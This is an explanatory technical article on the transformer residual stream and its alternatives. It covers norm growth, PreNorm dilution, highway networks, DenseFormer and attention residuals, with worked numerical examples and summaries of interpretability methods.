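# Alternatives to the shared residual stream in transformers

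## What is the residual stream?

The residual stream is the running total that carries information between processing steps in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer keeps one such total for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Each step computes something from the total and adds the result back, so every step works from the plain sum of everything before it. Newer designs change this. With attention residuals, for example, each step has its own learned weights for the earlier results. Such a change affects how well a model trains. It also affects how researchers find and alter abilities inside the model, because most of their methods were developed for models that use the plain sum.

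### From text to vectors and back

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system, and its English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training, in a table. This first vector, called the token embedding, had 512 entries in the basic 2017 model and can have more than ten thousand in large models today.

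A transformer also needs information about word order. The 2017 design added a position vector to each token's embedding. Most current models introduce position later, inside the attention module (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so the stream starts with only the token embedding.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two sublayers, an attention module and a feed-forward module, which do different jobs.

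Attention moves information between tokens. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", the model must bring information from the position of "keys" to the position of "cabinet". The attention sublayer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at "cabinet" with the key of every token so far, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the result at "cabinet" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A sublayer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The basic 2017 model had eight heads per attention sublayer, each working with vectors of 64 entries.

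The feed-forward module processes each token separately, using the same computation at every position. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a longer one (2,048 entries in the 2017 model), sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the module's neurons. The module can use information from other tokens only if attention has already added it to the token's vector.

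After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

### The same sum for every sublayer

A transformer adds each sublayer's output to that sublayer's input. This addition is called a residual connection, and it comes from image recognition, where *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) defined the output of a block as y = F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F is the function its layers compute. A transformer layer contains two residual connections, one around attention and one around the feed-forward module (Yang, Watson and colleagues, *The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025).

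Let h_l be the vector that enters sublayer l, counting attention and feed-forward modules separately, and let f_l be the computation in that sublayer. Then

h_l = h_(l-1) + f_(l-1)(h_(l-1))

where h_1 is the token embedding. (An attention sublayer also draws on the vectors of other tokens, which the formula leaves out to stay short.) Substituting the formula into itself until only the embedding remains gives the unrolled form:

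h_l = h_1 + f_1(h_1) + f_2(h_2) + … + f_(l-1)(h_(l-1))

A toy model with three sublayers and vectors of three numbers makes this concrete. The figures are invented.

| Step | Vector added | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | | h_1 = (2, 1, 0) |
| Sublayer 1 | (0, 0, 3) | h_2 = (2, 1, 3) |
| Sublayer 2 | (1, −1, 0) | h_3 = (3, 0, 3) |
| Sublayer 3 | (0, 4, −3) | h_4 = (3, 4, 0) |

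Sublayer 2 receives the sum of the embedding and the output of sublayer 1. Sublayer 3 receives that sum plus the output of sublayer 2, and a fourth sublayer would also receive the output of sublayer 3. The output of sublayer 1, (0, 0, 3), enters each of these sums with a weight of exactly 1. No sublayer after the second can receive it at half weight or without the output of sublayer 2. Later sublayers also can't tell from the sum (3, 0, 3) alone that the first 3 is a 2 from the embedding plus a 1 from sublayer 2.

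Residual connections therefore determine how information accumulates across layers. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot AI's Kimi Team, describes this as their neglected second role, alongside the well-known one of making deep networks trainable.

### Why the path stays clear

Training adjusts the numbers in the network in small steps. For each adjustable number, an algorithm computes how a slight change would alter the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. These rates of change make up the gradient. Each number is then moved in the direction that lowers the loss. The computation runs backwards from the output, so the gradient for an early sublayer has to pass through all the later ones.

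Suppose, in a network without residual connections, that each sublayer passes back a tenth of the signal it gets. After two sublayers a hundredth remains, and after fifty the signal has shrunk by a factor of 10^50. With a residual connection, each factor of 0.1 becomes 1 + 0.1. For two sublayers with factors a and b, the product is

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab

and the leading 1 belongs to a route that goes through neither sublayer. The full version has the same shape. Write E for the loss, h_L for the stream at the end, J_j for the matrix of derivatives of f_j, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is:

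∂E/∂h_l = ∂E/∂h_L · (I + J_(L-1)) · … · (I + J_l)

Multiplying out the brackets always yields one term that is just I. This term carries the gradient from the end of the network back to every earlier point without shrinking it.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out this argument and tested the effect of obstructing the direct path. Their 110-layer image classifier had a test error of 6.61% with plain addition. When they multiplied the carried-over vector by 0.5 at every addition, training failed. When they also halved the newly computed part, the network trained, but its test error was 12.35%. The network has 54 additions in a row, and 0.5 multiplied by itself 54 times is about 6 × 10^−17, so hardly any direct signal was left at the bottom. They also tried some learned alternatives on the direct path that could have reproduced plain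 addition, but these still ended with higher training error. He and colleagues concluded that the problem was optimisation, not what the networks could represent. The experiments used image networks much smaller than a language model, but the factors compound in the same way in any stack of this kind.

Transformers add a complication, because they also normalise their vectors. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition, which puts the operation right on the direct path: every step rescales the whole total, and the tidy sum with weights of 1 no longer holds. The alternative is pre-normalisation, or PreNorm, which normalises only the copy of the vector that goes into the sublayer:

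h_l = h_(l-1) + F_(l-1)(Norm(h_(l-1)))

The normalisation is now part of f, and the stream itself is not normalised until just before the unembedding. Each sublayer still computes from a rescaled total, but the rescaling divides every earlier output by the same number, so their relative sizes don't change.

In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong, Yang and colleagues proved that normalising after the addition makes the gradients near the output large in a simplified transformer at the start of training. Engineers had coped by using warm-up, which means beginning with tiny corrections and slowly enlarging them. On a German–English translation task, a model that normalised after the addition scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. PreNorm models reached comparable results without warm-up. According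 to *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026), modern language models typically use PreNorm because it keeps the additive path uninterrupted. But nothing then limits the size of the total, which can keep growing with depth until any one early output is a small share of it.

### A channel with room for many messages

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the now standard account of why dozens of outputs can be added to one vector without blurring into each other. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A sublayer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with the sublayer's input matrices, and "writes" to it by adding its output.

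Messages stay separate because a matrix can respond to some directions in the vector and ignore the rest. In the toy model, sublayer 1 writes only to the third number. If the input matrix of sublayer 3 reads only the third number, sublayer 3 receives the 3 exactly as sublayer 1 wrote it, even though the vector also contains the embedding and the output of sublayer 2. The third number forms a subspace, a part of the vector space that some components use and others don't. In real models, subspaces seldom line up with single entries. They can point in any direction, and rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. An attention head often handles only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that don't overlap in a stream of several thousand dimensions.

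Information in a subspace stays there until a later component removes it. Sublayer 3 of the toy model does this by adding −3 to the third number. The output of sublayer 1 is still in the sum with weight 1, but the later term cancels it, so a fourth sublayer that reads the third number gets 0. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models, such as neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights.

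The linear stream also allows a shortcut in analysis. Multiply the output matrix of an early component by the input matrix of a later one, and the product describes how strongly the later component picks up what the earlier one writes, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Researchers can compute them from the parameters alone, without running the model, since the stream carries every output forward at the same strength. (The calculation sets normalisation aside, as most work of this kind does.)

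However, the stream has too few dimensions to give every neuron a private subspace. A feed-forward module typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions. Networks seem to handle this through superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between features.

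The 2021 paper could not establish how far trained models communicate in this way, because the models it analyzed had at most two layers and no feed-forward modules. *Talking Heads*, a later study of two language models, supplies better evidence. It traced a mechanism that suppresses selected items from the context, and found that earlier layers write the relevant features into subspaces of very few dimensions, which later layers then read. One of these subspaces, in OpenAI's GPT-2, had three dimensions. This confirms that layers communicate this way in one mechanism, but nobody has a full inventory of which components use which parts of the stream.

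### Tools for reading and changing a model

Zhang and colleagues divide the field's practical methods into locating, which means finding the components responsible for a behaviour, and steering, which means intervening on those components in any way. Nearly all of these methods act on activations, the vectors a model computes while it runs, and very often on the residual stream.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a provisional guess at the next token. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that in GPT-2 these guesses move fairly steadily towards the final answer. However, *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

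A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a message describes a hazard, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses this limitation.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses an activation. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. If copying a single component's output changes the answer, that component probably matters for the task.

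A sparse autoencoder is a separate network used to deal with superposition. It is trained on the activations of a frozen model and expresses each activation as a combination of a few directions from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept.

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to shift its behaviour. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) computed one by subtracting the average residual stream over hazards the model had missed from the average over hazards it had caught. The paper reached a negative conclusion about such methods because the model's errors persisted even though its activations represented the hazards almost perfectly.

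A weight edit changes the model's parameters, so it lasts beyond a single run. Edits often target the second matrix of a feed-forward module, on the view that the first matrix detects a pattern, such as the name of a country, and the second writes the associated knowledge, such as its capital, into the stream. The right change to the second matrix makes the same name bring up a different capital. In a standard transformer, the altered output then enters the input of every later sublayer at full weight.

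## What is the case against a fixed sum of layer outputs?

*Attention Residuals* raises three objections to the fixed sum. First, attention and feed-forward sublayers receive the same total, though different mixtures of the earlier outputs might suit them better. Second, later sublayers cannot recover information lost in the addition. Third, the total grows in magnitude with depth, so later sublayers have to produce larger and larger outputs to change it noticeably, which can make training unstable.

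Output growth occurs alongside what researchers call PreNorm dilution, in which each layer's output becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. Dilution is easier to test than the other complaints because anyone can measure the relevant sizes in an open model.

### How fast the sum grows

The size of a vector is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For n outputs v_1 to v_n, the squared norm of their sum is

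‖v_1 + … + v_n‖² = ‖v_1‖² + … + ‖v_n‖² + (v_i · v_j, summed over all i ≠ j)

Suppose every output has norm 1. If the outputs are uncorrelated, their dot products average zero and the sum of n outputs has norm √n, which is 10 after 100 sublayers. If all the outputs point the same way, every dot product is 1 and the norm is n, so after 100 sublayers each output is only a hundredth of the total. Even slight alignment makes the norm much larger than in the uncorrelated case. With an average dot product of 0.1, the squared norm after 100 sublayers is 100 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, and the norm is 33.

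*Attention Residuals* puts the growth of the residual stream's norm at O(L), or at most proportional to the number of sublayers L, which is consistent with sublayer outputs that point in similar directions. Xiong and colleagues also derived linear growth for PreNorm, but for the squared norm at the start of training, so the norm itself grows like √L.

These calculations assume that outputs stay the same size, but in trained models they don't. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that after L uncorrelated outputs of norm 1, a new output needs a norm of about √L to overwrite the total. If every sublayer scales its output in proportion to the total, the total's norm grows exponentially, because each output that is perpendicular to the total and has a fraction c of its norm multiplies that norm by √(1 + c²).

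*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Between layers 5 and 41, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, to nearly five times its starting size. To cause this growth, each layer's output would need a norm about 30% as large as the stream's if it were uncorrelated with the stream, but only 4.5% as large if it pointed in the same direction. The actual outputs were smaller than the uncorrelated case requires, so they must have pointed partly along the stream.

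*SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), which *Attention Residuals* cites for dilution, also reports near-exponential rather than linear growth in the norm. But the amount of growth varies widely between models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that over the layers it analysed, the norm grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Any harm from dilution should therefore be much smaller in Gemma-2-2B.

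### Do later layers lose influence?

The Kimi Team measured output sizes in its baseline, a 27-layer, 48-billion-parameter model with standard residual connections, after training on a trillion tokens. The outputs got larger with depth, consistent with the complaint about growth. The gradients were disproportionately large in the earliest layers. Xiong and colleagues had predicted roughly equal gradients across layers at the start of training, so the imbalance probably develops later. An early output enters every later sublayer with weight 1, so its gradient includes a contribution from each, and the model has no coefficient it could lower to reduce any one contribution. It is unclear how much the imbalance matters, because the team used the Muon optimiser, which rescales the update to each weight matrix regardless of the gradient's size.

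Layer outputs don't necessarily grow as fast as the stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. This ratio held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and recovered only in the last few layers. One likely reason is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which makes it harder for late layers to produce larger outputs. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed what the layers after it computed or the predictions for later tokens. But it harmed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did, so the late layers were still useful.

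*Attention Residuals* also points to pruning, the removal of whole layers from a trained model. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) looked for the run of layers whose output differed least in direction from its input, deleted it, and trained the model a little further to recover lost performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama-2 models kept their accuracy until about half the layers were removed. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models.

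This supports the complaint less than it seems to. In the same study, scores on GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and on a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as any layers were removed. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tried harder to repair pruned models by training them on answers that the intact model had written. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required writing out a solution. Even full retraining on GSM8K's own practice problems brought it to 51.5% on that test, against 79.3% for the intact model.

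Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama made it fail at arithmetic like (7 + 5) − 6, even though the test scored only the first token of the answer. Without layer 23, a Qwen model often made bracket errors when writing code. So a layer that looks redundant on one test can be indispensable on another. Pruning experiments show that many layers change the stream only slightly on average, but they don't show that dilution is the reason.

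If dilution is why late layers contribute little, curbing it should make them more useful. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and found that the deeper ones had a larger final variance and less effective layers. This fits the theory but doesn't separate cause from effect. LayerNorm-Scaling tests the theory more directly by multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, which restrains the growth in variance. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this brought no discernible improvement in how much models used their later layers.

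Li and colleagues normalised the embedding, which flattened the growth in the early layers but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.4. That result is hard to interpret because the change also raised the stream's starting norm from about 2 to about 45, so the early layers' outputs were added to a much larger total.

The growing norm may even be useful. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that it lets old information fade without any sublayer deleting it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) argues that models learn to use it as a signal of depth, much as they use position signals for word order, and finds patterns consistent with this in the learned scales of LLaMA-2 7B's normalisation steps. Neither idea has decisive evidence, but both are reasons not to treat the growth as a fault in itself.

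### Selecting by direction

The usual reply to the complaint about selective access is that sublayers read subspaces of the stream. Attention and feed-forward sublayers have different input matrices, so they can extract quite different information from the same total. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) likewise describes later layers as able to choose, mix, ignore or amplify what the residual stream preserves.

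A later layer can select from the sum only by direction, so it cannot separate two earlier outputs that use the same directions. Such overlap is often unavoidable. In the basic 2017 transformer, the eight heads of one attention sublayer write 64 dimensions each, enough to cover all 512 dimensions of the stream. Later sublayers must then reuse directions unless earlier ones leave some free.

Reading from specific directions also helps against dilution. Normalisation divides the whole stream by one number, so something written at layer 5 of GPT-2 XL is about five times weaker by layer 41. A reading matrix can make up for this with weights five times as large, but those weights also amplify any interference in the same directions.

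Csordás and colleagues found that layers in trained models do use the outputs of much earlier layers. They subtracted one layer's output from the input of a later layer, kept everything in between unchanged, and measured how much the later layer's output changed. In Llama 3.1 70B, some layers had strong direct effects on much later ones. The claim in *Attention Residuals* that early-layer information "is buried and cannot be selectively retrieved" is therefore too strong for this model.

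Sublayers can also cancel earlier writes, at least roughly. Heimersheim and Turner expected this to be difficult because a sublayer receives only the normalised stream, so it lacks the true size of the vector it would have to subtract. Drowning out old information with something larger would be easier. But they found that the stream's norm falls in some EleutherAI models, so those models must be cancelling something. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a small model in which several attention heads remove what a first-layer head wrote. In Llama 3.1 70B, the outputs of many layers in the first half point partly against the stream. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as erasure, but caution that superposition makes such interpretations less certain.

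When a sublayer cancels an earlier output, every later sublayer loses access to it, and reading by direction can't fix this. In the earlier toy model, once sublayer 3 has cancelled the output of sublayer 1, a fourth sublayer can't recover it, whatever its weights. With separate access, sublayer 3 could have ignored that output and left it available to others. So the complaint about irreversible loss describes a real limit, which follows from the equations alone. The limit may not hurt trained models, though, since training can also steer a model away from erasing what it will need.

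### What would show a bottleneck

The sum is a bottleneck if earlier sublayers compute something that later ones could use but can no longer recover from the stream. To show this, researchers would have to find information that a probe can extract from the separate outputs but not from their sum, then give a later sublayer access to the separate outputs and show that predictions improve because of that information rather than extra parameters or easier training. Nobody seems to have carried out the whole test, though some experiments cover parts of it.

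*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how small changes to the stream at an early layer affect it at the end. It used effective rank, which counts the directions in which a change has an effect, giving more weight to strong effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank over the full depth was 6.7. In the OLMo model, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so the apparent bottleneck comes from training rather than from the addition of layer outputs. Effective rank is also a poor measure of capacity, because a few very strong directions can hide thousands of weaker ones that still carry information.

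Another approach is to narrow the stream and measure how much worse the model gets. Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) did this in *ResBM* to split a model across computers with slow connections. At each split they compressed the stream about 100-fold, from 4,096 numbers to about 41 in their 2-billion-parameter model. With eight or more parts, the loss of the models with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters rose by 0.24 to 0.30 nats, so the correct next token got roughly a quarter less probability on average. The experiment shows that a stream can be too narrow, but it doesn't show whether 4,096 dimensions are too few. Testing that would require widening the stream without changing the sublayers, which is close to what hyper-connections do.

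### The depth mixing matrix

*Attention Residuals* compares designs by means of a table, the depth mixing matrix. It has a row for each sublayer and a column for each earlier output, and each entry is the weight of that output in the sublayer's input. For a standard transformer with four sublayers, the lower triangle consists of ones:

| Input to | Embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
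| Sublayer 1 | 1 | | | |
| Sublayer 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Sublayer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sublayer 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These weights are fixed: they are part of the design, and training never changes them. Highway networks, which Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber introduced in 2015, shortly before residual networks, use learned gates instead:

h_l = (1 − g_l) h_(l-1) + g_l f_(l-1)(h_(l-1))

The gate g_l is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input. (Real highway networks have a separate gate for each entry of the vector.) Unrolling the formula gives products of gates:

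| Input to | Embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 1 | 1 | | | |
| Sublayer 2 | 1−g_2 | g_2 | | |
| Sublayer 3 | (1−g_2)(1−g_3) | g_2(1−g_3) | g_3 | |
| Sublayer 4 | (1−g_2)(1−g_3)(1−g_4) | g_2(1−g_3)(1−g_4) | g_3(1−g_4) | g_4 |

Each row sums to 1, so the total can't grow the way it does under PreNorm. If every gate is 0.5, the weights for sublayer 4 are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The weights depend on the input, but they aren't selective. The ratio of the embedding's weight to output 1's is (1−g_2) to g_2 in every row from the second on, because later gates shrink both by the same factor. Sublayer 4 therefore can't raise one and lower the other. The factors below 1 also weaken the direct path for gradients, the problem that He and colleagues found when they scaled that path in image networks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) revived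 the idea by combining a highway-style connection with normalisation after the addition, and they trained language models more than 1,000 layers deep.

DenseNet, an image-recognition network from 2017, gave each layer all the earlier outputs, joined end to end instead of added. This preserved each output but made the input longer with every layer. ELMo, a language model from 2018, kept the vectors short by taking a weighted average of its layers' outputs, with one learned weight per layer. It did this only once, when passing its results to another system, so in effect it had a single row of the table.

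Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *DenseFormer*, brought such averages into the transformer itself, with a new set of learned weights after every layer. In the simplified form that *Attention Residuals* uses, with an average before each sublayer, every entry is a constant of its own:

| Input to | Embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 1 | 1 | | | |
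| Sublayer 2 | a_20 | a_21 | | |
| Sublayer 3 | a_30 | a_31 | a_32 | |
| Sublayer 4 | a_40 | a_41 | a_42 | a_43 |

Sublayer 4 can now favour output 1 over the embedding even if sublayer 3 does the opposite. The weights add only a few thousand parameters to a model with about 100 billion. But they are learned-static, meaning that training sets them and they then stay the same for every token and every text.

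DenseFormer comes close to a direct test of the bottleneck because it adds little besides separate access to earlier layers' outputs. The results conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues report that it matched the perplexity of much deeper standard transformers, and that its weights drew on distant layers in a consistent pattern. When the Kimi Team trained a version for comparison, its loss was 1.767, against 1.766 for the standard model. If the sum made useful information unavailable to later layers, constant weights were not enough to recover it in that setting.

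Value residuals, also from 2024, are a narrower fix. They give later attention sublayers direct access to the value vectors computed by the first layer and leave the rest of the stream unchanged. MUDDFormer in 2025 and attention residuals in 2026 brought language models access to all earlier layer outputs with input-dependent weights, a combination that neither highway networks nor DenseFormer offers.

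## How do attention residuals let each layer choose what it reads?

With attention residuals (AttnRes), the embedding and all sublayer outputs are stored separately instead of being added into a running sum, and each sublayer reads its own weighted average of the earlier ones. The weights come from a softmax, as in ordinary attention, but this softmax compares earlier outputs for one token instead of comparing tokens. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnRes as a memory that gains an entry with every sublayer, whereas a standard transformer adds each output to a vector of fixed size.

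### Full AttnRes, step by step

In Full AttnRes, sublayer l can read from l sources: the embedding v_0 and the outputs v_1 to v_(l-1) of all earlier sublayers. For each token, the model builds the sublayer's input in four steps.

1. It turns each source into a key with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. All keys then have the same length, however large the sources were.
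2. It scores each source by taking the dot product of its key with w_l, the sublayer's pseudo-query: s_i = w_l · RMSNorm(v_i).
3. It applies softmax to the scores to get the routing weights α_i.
4. It adds up the original sources, not the normalised keys, using these weights: h_l = α_0 v_0 + α_1 v_1 + … + α_(l-1) v_(l-1).

The sublayer normalises h_l, as in any PreNorm model, and then computes its output, which joins the list as v_l. After the last sublayer, the model does one more weighted read to get the vector for the unembedding. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), which builds on Full AttnRes, uses a separate softmax for this last read, over the embedding and all sublayer outputs.

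While ordinary attention computes a new query for each token, the pseudo-query w_l is a learned parameter that stays the same for every token and every text. The routing weights still vary because the keys come from the token's own sources, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out. But a source's score depends only on its own direction, so the token's latest state can't change which direction scores highest for the sublayer.

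### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, two sublayers read the same three sources, (2, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). One has the pseudo-query (1, 0), and the other has (0, 1). Vectors in real models have thousands of entries.

| Source | Key | Score with (1, 0) | Weight | Score with (0, 1) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 | 0.525 | 0 | 0.128 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 0.128 | 1.41 | 0.525 |
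| (3, 3) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.347 | 1 | 0.347 |

The first sublayer's input is 0.525 × (2, 0) + 0.128 × (0, 1) + 0.347 × (3, 3), or about (2.09, 1.17). The second sublayer's input is about (1.30, 1.57). In a standard transformer, both would get the unweighted sum, (5, 4). The two inputs still differ after the normalisation that follows, which turns them into about (1.23, 0.69) and (0.90, 1.09), and the standard sum into about (1.10, 0.88).

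Now suppose that at another token the first two sources are (0, 2) and (1, 0). With the same parameters, including the pseudo-query (1, 0), the first sublayer gives them weights of 0.128 and 0.525, the reverse of before.

How much a source contributes to the input depends on its size as well as its routing weight. For the first sublayer, (2, 0) has the largest weight, but its weighted vector has a length of 1.05, against 1.47 for (3, 3). Normalising the keys removes size from the scores, but the sources are still averaged at full size. Without normalised keys, size would affect both the weights and the average. The scores would be 2, 0 and 3, and (3, 3) would get a weight of about 0.71.

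The length of the pseudo-query controls how sharply a sublayer selects among its sources. With (3, 0) instead of (1, 0), the weights become 0.77, 0.01 and 0.22. The weights are always positive, so a sublayer can nearly ignore a source but can't ignore it completely or subtract it.

Each output also influences its own weight. An output with a larger component along w_l gets a higher score from sublayer l, so training can change how much a later sublayer reads by changing what an earlier one writes. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, splits the gradient accordingly. If g is the gradient at the reader's input, then source i receives through that reader

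α_i g + α_i (g · (v_i − h_l)) ∇s_i

where ∇s_i is the rate at which the score changes with the source. The first term adjusts the output as information for the reader, and the second adjusts it as a key.

The design also depends on the sources being individual outputs. *Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) trains a version that reads running totals and calls it standard AttnRes, although the original reads separate outputs. Neighbouring totals share most of their terms, so their keys are almost the same and softmax gives them similar weights. In deep layers of a 28-layer model, the largest weight fell to about 0.2. It stayed near 0.6 in a version that reads the change made at each step, but that version also keeps the ordinary stream, so the choice of sources may not explain the whole difference.

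### Equal weights at the start

*Attention Residuals* requires every pseudo-query to start as a vector of zeros. All scores are then 0, so each sublayer begins with a plain average of its sources.

A plain average is the standard sum divided by the number of sources, and the sublayer's normalisation cancels that division. In the example, the average (1.67, 1.33) normalises to (1.10, 0.88), exactly like the sum (5, 4). So with zero pseudo-queries, the network computes the same function as a standard PreNorm transformer with the same parameters, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The gradients for those parameters are also the same. Layers begin to read selectively as training moves the pseudo-queries away from zero.

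Gradients still have a direct path, although the plain addition is gone. The final read includes every sublayer's output, so a gradient can travel from the end of the network to any sublayer through a single routing weight. A small routing weight weakens only one connection, whereas the factors of 0.5 that He and colleagues put on the direct path multiply together.

According to *Attention Residuals*, starting the pseudo-queries at zero prevents unstable training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, reimplemented the method with random starting values, and their 1.2-billion-parameter model ended with a loss 13% above the standard model's. But they also divided the scores by the square root of the vector length, which makes selection weaker for a pseudo-query of a given size. And they describe AttnRes as a replacement for the residual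 connection after attention, whereas the original design changes the input of both kinds of sublayer. Any of these differences could have caused the higher loss.

### Sums within depth blocks

Full AttnRes has to keep every sublayer output available until the last sublayer has run. In small training runs this needs no extra memory, because those outputs are already kept for computing the gradients. Large runs usually discard many intermediate results and recompute them later, and they split the layers across several machines. With Full AttnRes, they would have to store all the sublayer outputs and send them between machines.

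Block AttnRes shortens the list of sources by dividing the sublayers into blocks of S consecutive sublayers and adding up the outputs within each block, as a standard transformer does. Sublayers in later blocks read each finished sum as one source. Each sublayer reads the embedding, the sums of all finished blocks and, unless it is the first in its block, the partial sum of its own block.

For four sublayers in blocks of two, the depth mixing matrix looks like this, with a different set of weights p, q and r in each row:

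| Input to | Embedding | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer 1 | 1 | | | |
| Sublayer 2 | p_2 | q_2 | | |
| Sublayer 3 | p_3 | q_3 | q_3 | |
| Sublayer 4 | p_4 | q_4 | q_4 | r_4 |

Here, outputs 1 and 2 share a weight from sublayer 3 on because they are available only as a sum, whereas in Full AttnRes every entry in a row could be different. Suppose the embedding is (2, 0) and the two outputs are (0, 1) and (3, 3), which sum to (3, 4). With the pseudo-query (1, 0), sublayer 3 gives weights of 0.64 to the embedding and 0.36 to the block, so its input is (2.36, 1.45). With (0, 1), the weights are 0.24 and 0.76 and the input is (2.76, 3.02). Changing the pseudo-query can shift weight between the embedding and the block, but it cannot favour output 1 over output 2.

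The objections to the fixed sum therefore still apply within a block, including the permanent loss of whatever one output cancels in another. The first output in a block is the only one that a sublayer can read on its own, and only the next sublayer can do so. After that, the partial sum includes a second output.

The number of blocks, N, determines how coarse the access is. One sublayer per block gives Full AttnRes, while a single block for the whole network gives a standard residual stream plus separate access to the embedding. The 48-billion-parameter model in *Attention Residuals* has 54 sublayers in nine blocks of six, so each read involves at most ten sources. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight sublayers (four layers).

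Kimi (2026) names AttnRes as one of two architectural changes behind Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3's blocks are much larger. Su reports 93 layers in eight blocks, so each block sum combines about 23 sublayer outputs on average. Each sublayer attends over at most nine vectors, most of which are small residual streams.

Dividing the network into blocks may also waste much of the first block's depth. In the trained models that *DepthBench* (2026) examined, sublayers in the first block gave almost no weight to the partial sum and kept rereading the embedding, which suggests that they hardly build on one another's results.

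### Computing in two phases

Pseudo-queries are known before the model processes any text, and the sums of all earlier blocks are final when a new block begins. The model can therefore score those sums for every sublayer in the new block in one operation, before the first sublayer runs. Only the new block's partial sum must be scored later, as the sublayers run.

In the first phase, the model computes two things for each sublayer in the block from the finished sources b_i and their scores s_i:

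A = Σ e^(s_i) b_i and Z = Σ e^(s_i)

In the second phase, it runs the sublayers in order. When a sublayer's turn comes, the model scores the current partial sum b, calls that score s, and merges it with the stored results:

h = (A + e^s b) / (Z + e^s)

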